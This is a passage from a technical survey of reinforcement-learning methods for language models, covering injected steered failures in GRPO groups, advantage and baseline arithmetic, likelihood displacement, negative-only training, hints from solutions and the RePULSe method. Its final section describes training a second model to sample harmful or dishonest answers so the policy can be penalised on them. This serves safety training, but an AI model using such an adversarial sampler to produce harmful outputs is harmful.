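Keeping steering off trains the model that people will use and gives a stronger push at the start of the loop. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, which is 0.99 with steering off and 0.1 with it on. The disadvantage is that the update pushes down a token that is already unlikely under the policy, which can have side effects on the other tokens.

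### Choosing the reward and the baseline

Suppose a group of eight contains seven wrong answers with a reward of 0 and an injected loop with a reward of −1. The mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each wrong answer gets an advantage of 0.125/0.331 = +0.38, and the loop gets −2.65. The update therefore makes the seven wrong answers more likely because their reward is higher than the loop's. The same happens under DAPO's reward if a wrong answer gets −1 and the length penalty lowers the loop's reward to −2.

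The next table compares this with three alternatives. The leave-one-out baseline, which Lambert describes, compares each rollout with the average of the others. The methods in the last two rows don't divide by the standard deviation.

| Scoring | Each wrong answer | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Loop earns −1, standard GRPO | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Loop earns 0, standard GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| Loop earns −1, leave-one-out baseline | +0.14 | −1 |
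| Loop earns −1, baseline from normal rollouts only | 0 | −1 |

Giving the loop the same reward as a wrong answer avoids reinforcing wrong answers, but it also means the loop isn't penalised on prompts the model can't solve. Giving the loop a lower reward and computing the baseline from only the normal rollouts penalises the loop without reinforcing the wrong answers. On these prompts, the trainer can't divide by the standard deviation of the normal rollouts' rewards, because it is zero.

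The harm from reinforcing wrong answers is easy to overstate, because the updates from equal positive advantages on rollouts sampled from the policy cancel on average. Zero-reward padding is mostly noise for the same reason. But each update still makes the sampled answers more likely and the others less likely, and on a hard prompt the others include the rare correct answer that the model needs to keep.

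Lowering the loop's reward further doesn't help much. In a group with four correct answers (reward 1), three wrong ones (reward 0) and a loop, standard GRPO gives these advantages:

| Reward for the loop | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| −1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| −5 | +0.59 | +0.07 | −2.57 |

A lower reward for the loop weakens the penalty on ordinary mistakes. Wrong answers start to receive a positive advantage once the loop's penalty exceeds the number of correct answers in the group. The loop's advantage can never fall below $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −2.65 for a group of eight, so past a certain point a larger penalty only shrinks the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers.

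Whether the baseline should include the injected loop may depend on the group. When all the normal rollouts are correct, including it does no obvious harm, since doing so reinforces correct answers. When they are all wrong, excluding it seems safer. But excluding it from every group's baseline means the advantages in a group no longer sum to zero and the negative updates outweigh the positive ones.

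### The squeezing effect

A language model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lowering one token's probability therefore raises others, but not evenly. If the trainer takes a step of size η to reduce the log-probability of token y, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\,\pi_k \quad (k\neq y).$$

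Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. The table shows one step with η = 1, which is larger than would be used in real training.

| Next token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely continuation | 80% | +0.80 | 89.0% |
| Second choice | 15% | +0.15 | 8.7% |
| Third choice | 4% | +0.04 | 2.1% |
| Token that starts a loop | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

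The loop token loses 0.8 percentage points, while the leading token gains 9. Most of that gain comes from two alternatives that were not errors. *SPS* (2026) describes this squeezing effect as one reason reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's answers.

How much squeezing occurs depends on how often the trainer penalises the token. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the change for a policy that minimises the probability of an error token as

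$$\Delta z_k \propto \pi_\theta(y_{\text{err}})\,\pi_\theta(k).$$

The first factor is the error's probability, so the effect is tiny for a rare failure in ordinary training. Injection removes this factor, which strengthens the squeezing and the correction by the same amount. An exact importance weight would undo both increases.

Squeezing could even make endless repetition worse. It concentrates probability on the leading token, much as lowering the temperature does, and Pipis and colleagues found that looping was most common at temperature zero. The steered runs in *Qwen-Scope* greatly reduced looping, so squeezing did not cancel the benefit there. However, *Qwen-Scope* does not report whether the model's answers became less varied.

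### Likelihood displacement

The squeezing calculation assumes that the logits at one position can change independently. In a real model, all positions share parameters, so penalising a bad answer can also make a good answer less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured it in GRPO. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they restored the original parameters, made one update and recorded the average change in the log-probability of the $N^+$ correct answers:

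$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i=1}^{N^+}\big[\ln\pi_{\theta'}(y_i^+\mid x)-\ln\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x)\big].$$

The update was meant to make these answers more likely, but some barely gained probability and others became less likely. When the trainer ignored the wrong answers by setting every negative advantage to zero, the gains were much larger, in many cases several times as large.

Dropping all negative updates, by training only on positive advantages, lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five mathematics tests from 41.1% with ordinary GRPO to 39.8%. Negative updates did harm mainly when wrong answers were almost right, or gave the right answer in the wrong format, because GRPO also penalises the reasoning they share with correct answers.

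Deng, Ren and colleagues therefore score each token of a wrong answer by how much penalising it would hurt the correct answers in the group:

$$s_{k'} = \sum_{i=1}^{N^+}\sum_{k}\alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_k^{(i)},\,h_{k'}\rangle.$$

Here $h_{k'}$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token k′ of the wrong answer, and $h_k^{(i)}$ is the hidden state for token k of the i-th correct answer. The weight α measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. A high score means the model represents the two contexts similarly. The trainer reduces the penalty on tokens whose score is above a threshold. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less.

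The method, called negative token hidden reward, improved average accuracy over GRPO in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The tests were small, and the largest gain, on Qwen2.5-3B, came from a 12.5-point rise on one contest, while changes on the other four tests roughly cancelled out. The likelihood measurements are stronger evidence than these scores.

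The opening of a steered loop is often sound, and its hidden states are then nearly the same as those of a normal answer's opening. Penalising such an opening risks displacement and does nothing to discourage loops. The first occurrence of the repeated sentence may also be good. It would therefore make sense to set the advantage to zero before the second occurrence and penalise the text from there.

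For code-switching, the penalty might need to cover only one token. *Qwen-Scope* found that in answers that switched to Chinese, a Chinese-language feature grew stronger over the tokens before the switch and peaked at the switch in all five models. Removing the feature's direction at the last token before the switch made switching less common, while removing the direction of an unrelated language had almost no effect. A penalty on the first Chinese token alone would still send a gradient back to the activations that led to it.

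Displacement can also build up until training fails. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studied models that call a search tool. In one run, the likelihood of correct responses dropped sharply after step 120, the gradients surged and the reward began to fall. The paper attributes the instability partly to unfamiliar text from the tool. Injected failures also expose the model to such text, so the log-probability of correct rollouts and the size of the gradient are worth monitoring.

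### Why the push does not stop by itself

A positive update weakens as it succeeds. Once the policy gives a token a probability of 99%, the gradient on its logit is only 0.01. A negative update instead gets stronger as the token becomes less likely. Its gradient has a magnitude of 0.5 when the token's probability is 50%, 0.99 at 1% and 0.9999 at 0.01%, so training continues to penalize text at almost full strength even when the policy almost never produces it.

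Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, analyse this for training that reuses stored data. The outcome depends on the ratio of the total weight of negative updates to that of positive ones. If the ratio is below 1, training can settle at a stable point, and adding negative examples may give better results than using positive examples alone. At 1 the policy generally keeps drifting, and above 1 there is no stable point.

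The theory assumes fixed data, whereas rare-negative augmentation generates new failures at every step. However, strong steering could keep producing loops that the unsteered policy no longer would, which might have an effect similar to training on fixed data.

Their remedy is to reduce the penalty once the text becomes too unlikely. For a token with probability π, the multiplier is

$$\omega = \min\big\{1,\ (\pi/\pi_0)^{\beta}\big\},$$

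where $\pi_0$ is a threshold and β sets how fast the penalty fades. With $\pi_0$ = 0.001 and β = 1, a token with a probability of 0.0001 gets a tenth of the penalty. Above the threshold nothing changes, so a developer can keep the full boost while the failure is still a realistic risk. Setting the threshold too high would remove the boost from the rare failures that the method is meant to correct.

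Huo and colleagues tested this on an arithmetic puzzle, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a fixed set of right and wrong answers. With the fading penalty, the model solved 15.7% of puzzles within eight attempts, compared with 14.2% with a uniformly smaller penalty and 14.0% when trained only on correct answers. These results come from the best settings in a search with two runs per setting, so the advantage is tentative.

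PPO-style clipping does not provide the same protection, because it limits the pace of the change in a token's probability but not the total change. Even when the clip stops the downward push after a fall of about 20%, the next batch starts from the new value. After ten batches with similar loops, the probability could be down by almost 90%.

In the other direction, when the advantage is negative, the gradient grows without limit in proportion to the ratio, as Lambert's formulas show. This is a serious problem if the ratio's denominator comes from the steered model. Suppose steering lowers a sensible word's probability from 0.6 to 0.02, and the steered model still chooses it. The ratio is 30, and with an advantage of −2.65 the word gets a weight of about −79. The trainer would penalise ordinary text severely, while the clip would prevent a penalty on the token that started the loop.

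Group Sequence Policy Optimization, another variant that Lambert covers, uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. In a loop of 20,000 tokens, a single token with a ratio of 0.011 lowers that mean only to 0.9998. This is within DAPO's limits, so the token that starts the loop would keep its gradient. Computing both probabilities with steering off is simpler and avoids both very high and very low ratios.

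### Very long loops

Suppose a group contains seven correct answers of 1,000 tokens each and an injected loop of 20,000 tokens. Each correct answer has an advantage of +0.38, and the loop has an advantage of −2.65. The total weight on the correct answers and on the loop depends on how the trainer averages the loss.

| Averaging | Total positive weight | Total negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Over each answer, then over answers (GRPO) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
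| Over all tokens in the group (DAPO) | 0.10 | 1.96 |
| Over all tokens, with the loop cut at 1,500 tokens | 0.31 | 0.47 |

DAPO's averaging gives the negative side 20 times the weight of the positive side, far above the ratio of 1 at which Huo and colleagues predict drift. The figures overstate the imbalance in the gradient, because deep in a loop the policy gives each next token a probability close to 1, which produces small gradients.

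A long loop also reduces the weight of the other answers in the group. The group has 27,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 in a group of eight normal answers, so each token of a normal answer has less than a third of its usual weight. If every group contained an injected loop, the model would learn its main task more slowly.

GRPO's averaging restores the balance but spreads the penalty evenly over 20,000 tokens, so the few that start the loop receive very little of it. If generation stops soon after a detector confirms the loop, both problems are solved and no time is spent generating the rest. The trainer then has to assign the low reward itself, because a short loop won't trigger DAPO's length penalty.

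### Settings to try first

No published experiment has tested these settings together. The last column gives the evidence for each.

| Choice | Starting point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injected failures | One per group, or one in every few groups if the model's answers become less varied | *Qwen-Scope* used one per group; the reduction is inference |
| Importance weight | None, since an exact weight would remove the boost | Inference from the calculation |
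| Probabilities in the update | Steering off for both | Inference |
| Reward | Slightly below that of an ordinary wrong answer | Inference |
| Baseline | All rollouts when the normal ones are all correct; normal rollouts only when they are all wrong | Inference |
| Penalised tokens | From the second occurrence of the repeated text, or the first token in the wrong language | Inference, with indirect support from the mathematics experiments of Deng, Ren and colleagues |
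| Length of loops | Cut shortly after the detector confirms the loop | Inference |
| Very unlikely text | Fade the penalty below a probability threshold | Huo and colleagues, on one small model with fixed data |
| Large ratios | Cap the ratio when the advantage is negative | Inference from the objective |
| When to stop | Stop injecting once the failure rate in normal rollouts reaches the target | Inference |

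To decide when to stop injecting failures, the developer has to measure separately how often the policy fails without injection, because that rate can't be inferred from the injected failures. If the rate rises again after injection stops, the developer can resume at a lower frequency.

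## Choosing between induced failures and guided successes

A trainer can also supply successes that the model would rarely or never produce by itself. The Qwen team tried this before it turned to inducing failures. It steered the model along sparse-autoencoder features to generate better answers for training. *Qwen-Scope* reports two problems with this approach but gives no figures for either. Steering alone could not produce correct answers to tasks that need precise reasoning over several steps. Steering could also make the text less fluent, and a model trained on such text may pick up its unnatural patterns.

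The team concluded that steering was better suited to producing failures than successes. It argued that bad behaviour is easier to induce than correct answers, and that clumsy writing does no harm in a text the model learns to avoid.

### Why failures are easier to induce

Steering can induce a loop more easily than a correct solution, because a loop only has to start once, while a solution needs every step to be right. If steering raises the reliability of each step in a 20-step derivation from 90% to 95%, the whole derivation is correct 36% of the time, up from 12%. If steering instead gives each of 20 sentences a 10% chance of starting an endless loop, 88% of answers will loop. Steering also adds the same direction at every token, which suits a constant tendency such as repetition better than a derivation whose steps all differ.

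This argument is weaker for subtle failures. A convincing but wrong proof has to be right in most places, so producing one may take almost as much control as producing a correct one. The Qwen team's experience also does not rule out steering towards successes, since Zeng et al. and Le et al. both steer models towards useful reasoning.

### When the model learns to avoid the wrong thing

The claim that clumsy writing does no harm is less certain. If every injected loop is also oddly worded, the model can lower the probability of these texts by avoiding the odd wording, and it may keep producing fluent loops of its own.

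A simple calculation shows how much could be lost. Let $g_{\text{inj}}$ be the direction in parameter space that makes the injected loop more probable, and $g_{\text{nat}}$ the same for a natural loop. A small update against the injected loop changes the two log-probabilities in the ratio

$$\frac{\Delta\log\pi(\text{natural})}{\Delta\log\pi(\text{injected})} = \frac{\langle g_{\text{nat}},\,g_{\text{inj}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{inj}}\|^2}.$$

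Suppose $g_{\text{inj}}$ is the sum of a part for looping, which natural loops share, and an unrelated part for the odd wording. Half of the reduction carries over to natural loops if the two parts are equally large, but only a tenth does if the wording part is three times as large as the looping part.

A developer can measure this ratio by making one update on injected loops and checking how the log-probability of stored natural loops changes. Steered answers that did not loop are a useful comparison. If their log-probability falls as much as that of the injected loops, the model is mostly learning to avoid the effects of steering.

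A control would test the same thing over a whole training run. The trainer would steer one rollout per group in an unrelated direction, strongly enough to make the writing equally clumsy, and give that rollout the same low reward. *Qwen-Scope* reports no such control, though its held-out tests show that at least some of the training carried over.

### What a success adds

A success shows the model what to do, while a failure only rules out one answer. How much this difference matters depends on how often the model already succeeds. If a model loops in 0.36% of its answers, another answer without a loop gives it almost no new information. In information theory, the surprise of an outcome with probability P is $\log_2(1/P)$ bits, which is 0.005 bits for an answer without a loop and 8.1 bits for an answer with one. On a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, a failure carries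 0.001 bits and a success carries 10 bits.

When training takes probability away from a failure, the model's other answers gain it roughly in proportion to how likely they already are. If 80% of the answers without loops are correct, most of the probability taken from loops goes to correct answers. On the problem with a success rate of 0.1%, almost all of the probability taken from one wrong answer goes to other wrong answers, so eliminating a wrong answer that the model gives 20% of the time would raise the success rate only to 0.125%.

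GRPO usually doesn't even get that far on such problems, because it learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails.

### Hints from a correct solution

Hard problems of this kind are common. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (*POPE*, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in a standard mathematics training set, given 32 attempts at each. They then collected problems that the model failed to solve in 128 attempts and tried to train it on them.

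Encouraging more varied answers, through a bonus for randomness or a looser upper clipping limit, made the model's word choices increasingly random but did not make many more problems solvable. Adding easier problems helped at first, but progress on the hard ones then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the answers that already earn rewards at the expense of the rest.

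Their own method, privileged on-policy exploration, gives the model the opening of a human-written solution:

1. The trainer tries openings of several evenly spaced lengths and keeps the shortest one from which the model reaches a correct answer. If none works, it picks a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
2. It adds this opening to the problem, with an instruction to study it and continue from there.
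3. It trains on equal numbers of problems with and without the hint.

The update applies only to text the model writes itself, so the model never has to imitate the human solution. The method is the counterpart of Kim and colleagues' failed prefixes, which made easy problems harder.

With hints, the model solved 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts. After training, its accuracy on new contest problems rose from 48% to as much as 58% for a single attempt, and from 77% to as much as 83% for 16 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning might account for part of the improvement on contest problems, since the comparison is with the untrained model.

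Users won't supply a hint, so what the model learns with one has to carry over to problems without one. To test a possible explanation of why it does, Qu and colleagues told the model not to restate or revisit anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. Restating and revisiting the hint seems to lead the model through steps it could also reach unaided. The hint must also be short. An earlier version of the work, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, warns that the new skill won't carry over if the hint makes the problem much easier.

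### Solutions from a stronger model

A trainer can also put a complete solution from a stronger model into the group. If seven of the model's own rollouts fail and the imported solution succeeds, GRPO assigns the same advantages as it does to a group with seven correct answers and one injected loop, but with the signs reversed.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) describes a method of this type, LUFFY, which trains a model on both outside solutions and the model's own rollouts. At first the model mostly imitated the outside solutions, and its answers grew towards their length. Its own rollouts gradually became more important, and its training reward rose above that of a model trained without outside solutions. Its answers also stayed more varied throughout. However, the earlier version of the hint paper calls the gains from bigger models' solutions marginal and points out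 that the bigger model's ability limits them.

Imported solutions are off-policy, so they raise the same question as steered loops about which probability to divide by. Unlike with steered loops, dividing by the stronger model's probability doesn't cause clipping to remove the gradient, because the advantage is positive. But the ratio still multiplies the gradient. If a decisive token has a probability of 0.9 under the stronger model and 0.01 under the policy, it gets about 1% of the normal weight, even though it's the token the policy most needs to learn. Dividing by the policy's own earlier probability restores the full weight.

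The text must also be worth imitating. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on human solutions and found that the model memorised them over many passes, which left too little variety for later reinforcement learning. When they stopped fine-tuning earlier, the model did not write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

### Using failures to find the decisive step

Trainers can also use failures to find where a positive example is most useful. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *RMSWeb* for models that carry out tasks on websites. They collected runs by a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and fine-tuned two smaller models on the successful ones. Then they compared successful and failed runs of the same task, searching backwards for the last point where the two had reached similar pages but taken different actions. A language model's label for the type of failure guided the search.

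This gave about 4,500 decisive steps. Reinforcement learning used only the page and action from the successful run. The smaller model proposed several actions for each page, and each proposal earned a reward of 1 if it matched the successful action, 0.7 if it got the essentials right, 0.3 if only the type of action was right, and 0 otherwise.

The trainer used a group for a GRPO update only if its rewards differed and at least one proposal was good enough. Without the second condition, the best of several wrong actions would get a positive advantage. The trainer instead trained the model on the correct action by supervised learning for up to 64 of the rejected groups per step.

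The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model completed on three tests. Each row from the third onwards is a separate run that started from the fine-tuned model.

| Training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 36.6 | 23.3 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-5.1's successes | 82.7 | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on all steps | 84.4 | 60.8 | 53.0 |
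| Decisive steps, without teaching on rejected groups | 84.7 | 60.6 | 56.7 |
| Decisive steps, with DAPO | 84.9 | 62.7 | 54.7 |
| Decisive steps, full method | 86.4 | 66.4 | 57.7 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger model, which is hard to reconcile with the view that imitation yields only marginal gains. But the tasks differ, and a short, structured web action is easier to copy than a long chain of mathematical reasoning.

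Training only on the decisive steps also helped, since reinforcement learning on all steps did worse on every test. Liu and colleagues did not try injecting the failed run's action as a negative, though the model's own wrong proposals did get negative advantages. We therefore can't conclude from their experiment that the successful action is better to train on than the failed one. The method also can't reward a valid action that differs from the recorded one.

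### Training on failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. One run updated the model only on correct rollouts and another only on wrong ones. A third used both but gave correct rollouts a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

The table gives Pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, followed by Pass@256.

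| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| Both, with correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Training on wrong rollouts alone brought single-attempt accuracy within two points of GRPO's and kept the model's ability to find a solution when given many attempts. Training on correct rollouts alone narrowed the range of the model's answers. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 56.7% is one problem.

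These results fit the account of how training redistributes probability. The untrained model could already solve 97% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so taking probability away from wrong answers left more for correct ones. Zhu and colleagues say that negative training refines what a model already knows and doesn't add new behaviour. They also found that performance declined after hundreds of updates on wrong rollouts alone, but not when correct rollouts kept a small weight.

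The finding about variety may not hold for rare failures. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first is wrong. Using the formula for the squeezing effect with η = 1, one step against the first token makes the probabilities more even, at about 44%, 44% and 12%. Wrong answers in mathematics often contain such likely tokens. But the token that starts a rare loop is already unlikely, so penalising it makes the leading token more dominant.

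### Checkers that can only prove an answer wrong

Rewarding successes requires a checker that can recognise them, and many checkers can't do this. For example, a failed test shows that a program is wrong, but a program that passes a few tests may still contain errors. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this asymmetry on answers from Qwen3-4B.

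| Checker and test set | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Share of wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Public tests, TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Constraint checks, ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Language model looking for errors, OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

GRPO would reinforce every accepted answer, including the wrong ones. Negative-only policy optimization leaves accepted answers alone and penalises the rejected ones with the loss

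$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{rejected}}\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta\Delta_i}\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}.$$

Here c is the number of accepted answers among the G rollouts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and β sets how quickly the penalty fades. The push on an answer's log-probability is proportional to $2/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta_i})$. This factor is 1 when the answer is as likely as under the reference model. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely.

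The factor c/G makes the penalty strongest on prompts where most answers pass, and removes it where none do, because the model has produced no better answer there. This suits rare failures, since the factor is 0.94 when one of 16 rollouts fails. *F-GRPO*, by contrast, reduces updates on prompts where failures are rare.

Xu and colleagues compared the method with GRPO and with Zhu and colleagues' weighted version. The table gives Qwen3-4B's Pass@1, Pass@16 and Pass@512 on two programming tests.

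| Training | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 / 41.2 / 51.1 | 26.0 / 34.4 / 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 / 43.8 / 48.5 | 29.4 / 36.2 / 41.7 |
| Both, with correct ones at low weight | 22.4 / 47.6 / 63.6 | 26.2 / 38.5 / 48.6 |
| Negative-only | 26.9 / 50.5 / 67.0 | 25.3 / 39.6 / 50.9 |

Negative-only training was the best of the four with 16 or more attempts, but it hardly changed single-attempt accuracy. GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy by 12 points on CodeContests despite its unreliable rewards. Negative-only training is therefore much more attractive when something downstream can pick the right program out of many than when users take the first answer.

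A loop detector is also a one-sided checker, since an answer without a loop may still be wrong. If the detector supplies the whole reward, GRPO will reinforce every answer that doesn't loop.

Even rejections become unreliable when the failure is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of loops and wrongly flags 1% of normal answers. If 0.36% of answers are loops, only about a quarter of the flagged answers are loops. But if steering produces a loop 80% of the time, 99.7% of the flagged steered answers are loops. A developer with an imperfect detector could therefore apply the loop penalty only to steered rollouts.

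### A decision rule

No published experiment has compared induced failures with guided successes against the same rare failure, so the following rule is inferred from separate results. The right row can differ from prompt to prompt.

| Situation | What to train on |
|---|---|
| At least half of ordinary groups contain the failure | Ordinary rollouts, with a penalty for the failure |
| The failure is rare and the model usually succeeds | Induced failures |
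| The model almost never succeeds, but a good solution exists | Hints from that solution, or the whole solution |
| A failed and a successful run split at an identifiable step | The successful action at that step |
| The checker can prove answers wrong but not right | Rejected answers only |

When a failure is common, the developer only needs to make sure that it earns a lower reward than other answers. At Liquid AI's early loop rate of 15.74%, for example, 94% of groups of 16 answers contain a loop, and the average group has 2.5.

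Extra successes would add little when failures are rare and successes are common. At Liquid AI's final loop rate of 0.36%, 5.6% of groups contain a loop. Suppose the model also answers 80% of the prompts correctly. Steering one response per group into a loop makes loops about 17 times as common in training, and the probability that training takes away from loops goes mostly to correct answers.

Suppose a model fails a contest problem 128 times in a row, but the developer has a written solution. With the first fifth of that solution as a hint, the model succeeds in 20% of attempts, so 97% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. The developer then trains on the problem with and without the hint. If the developer has only a stronger model's solution, the opening of that solution can serve as the hint. If there is no solution, the developer should set the problem aside, since more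 failures won't help.

Suppose two runs of a travel agent reach the same hotel page and differ at the decisive step, where one enters June and the other correctly enters July. The developer trains the model on that page with July as the target. If the model proposes eight actions there and only some are right, a GRPO update works. If all eight are wrong, supervised training on the correct action is safer.

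Public tests can pass a program that is wrong. Suppose a programming model writes 16 programs, of which ten pass the public tests and six fail. Xu and colleagues found that 24% of Qwen3-4B's passing programs on LiveCodeBench were wrong, so two or three of these ten probably are too. GRPO would give all ten, including the wrong ones, an advantage of +0.77. Negative-only training penalises the six failures at 10/16 of full strength and leaves the other ten alone. If users will run only the first program they get, the developer should also train a GRPO version and compare the two on single attempts.

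## Lowering the rate of rare harmful outputs

Harmful and dishonest answers are harder to train away than loops, and missing one does more harm. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once in a million answers, a service that handles a billion requests will give it about 1,000 times. A training run that samples 8,192 rollouts per step, as the published DAPO run did, would produce such advice about once every 122 steps.

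Harmful or dishonest answers are also harder to detect than repeated text. A simple program can count repetition, but whether an answer is harmful or dishonest depends on its meaning. The trainer therefore needs a reward model or another language model to judge it, and both make mistakes.

There may also be no single feature to steer. The Qwen team could start a loop by amplifying a few repetition features, but a dishonest answer can have many causes. Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science Blog that after Claude 4 it did not at first know what caused its models' failures in safety tests, or which fixes would work outside the scenarios it had already found.

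### Training a second model to find bad answers

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe (Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences), a method for reducing failures that ordinary reinforcement learning stops sampling as the policy improves. RePULSe trains a second model to produce bad answers, then makes the policy less likely to give them. It needs a reward model that gives bad answers low scores, but doesn't need a steering direction or a collection of known failures.

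The method starts by defining the distribution of bad answers it aims to sample. For a prompt q and an answer o with reward r(q, o), this target distribution is

$$\sigma_\theta(o\mid q) \propto \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,e^{-\beta r(q,o)}.$$

The first factor favours answers the policy might give, the second favours answers with low rewards, and β sets the balance between them. Suppose the policy gives a harmful answer with probability 0.01%, and its reward is one point below every other answer's. With β = 10, the second factor weights the harmful answer about 22,000 times as heavily as each other answer, so it makes up 69% of the target distribution.

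A large β can also narrow the target too much. If the policy is equally likely to give two kinds of harmful answer and one scores half a point lower, that one gets 148 times the weight at β = 10. Training could then neglect a slightly milder failure that occurs more often.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a target containing only answers with rewards below a threshold. It worked less well in limited tests, possibly because the second model learns nothing from a sample with no answers below the threshold. The exponential target always gives more weight to the worst answers in the sample, so the second model can move gradually towards harmful answers.

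Sampling directly from the target would require scoring every possible answer, so the second model, the proposal, learns to approximate the target. The proposal can start as a copy of the policy and trains alongside it. If μ is the proposal's distribution over answers, training minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\sigma_\theta\,\|\,\mu)$, a divergence that is large when the proposal gives little probability to answers that are likely under the target. This encourages the proposal to cover many kinds of bad answer. Minimising the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\sigma_\theta)$, could let it concentrate on one kind.

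The update to the proposal's parameters ξ is

$$\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_\theta}\big[\nabla_\xi\log\mu(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta(o_{<t}\mid q)\,\mu(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}\big[\nabla_\xi\log\mu(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\big]\Big).$$

The first term makes the tokens of bad answers more probable. In the second term, the policy supplies the text so far and the proposal supplies the next token. This term averages to zero but prevents a feedback loop. If every sampled answer to a prompt is the same, the two terms cancel. With the first term alone, the trainer would reinforce that answer and make it more common in the next sample. Training with the first term alone did about as well as training with both terms in a toy experiment but worse in larger ones.

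### Adding the penalty to ordinary training

Each training step proceeds as follows:

1. The trainer samples several answers to each prompt from the proposal and scores them.
2. It gives each answer the importance weight $\tilde{w}_i = \pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)\,e^{-\beta r(q,o_i)}/\mu(o_i\mid q)$, then rescales the weights for each prompt to sum to 1.
3. It updates the proposal with these weighted answers.
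4. It samples and scores a separate set of answers from the policy.
5. It updates the policy with both sets.

The weights correct for the difference between the proposal and the target, but bad answers still get more emphasis than they would at their natural frequency under the policy.

The policy's update is

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\sigma_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big].$$

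The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the leave-one-out average as the baseline b. The second term lowers the log-probability of bad answers, and α sets its strength. Values of α between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Higher values hurt average performance too much, and lower values did little to reduce bad answers.

The second term helps because it can lower a rare failure's logit much more than the first term does, as in the two-outcome model used earlier. Let p be the failure's probability under the policy, $\sigma_f$ its share of the target distribution, and Δ the gap in reward between success and failure. The first term pushes the failure's logit by −Δp(1 − p) and the second by $-\alpha(\sigma_f-p)$. With p = 0.01%, Δ = 10, α = 0.1 and a target made up almost entirely of the failure, the first push is about −0.001 and the second about −0.1.

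The second push fades only when the policy's probability of the failure, p, is small enough to offset the exponential factor. With β = 10 and a reward gap of one point, the failure's share of the target drops to half when p is about 0.005%. With a gap of ten points, the push practically never fades.

RePULSe keeps bad answers out of the baseline for normal rollouts. Zhao and colleagues first tried comparing each bad answer with the average reward of the target distribution. That reinforced the least bad answers in the sample, and the policy soon learned to give bad answers. This experiment supports the concern that an injected failure with a very low reward can make other wrong answers look good.

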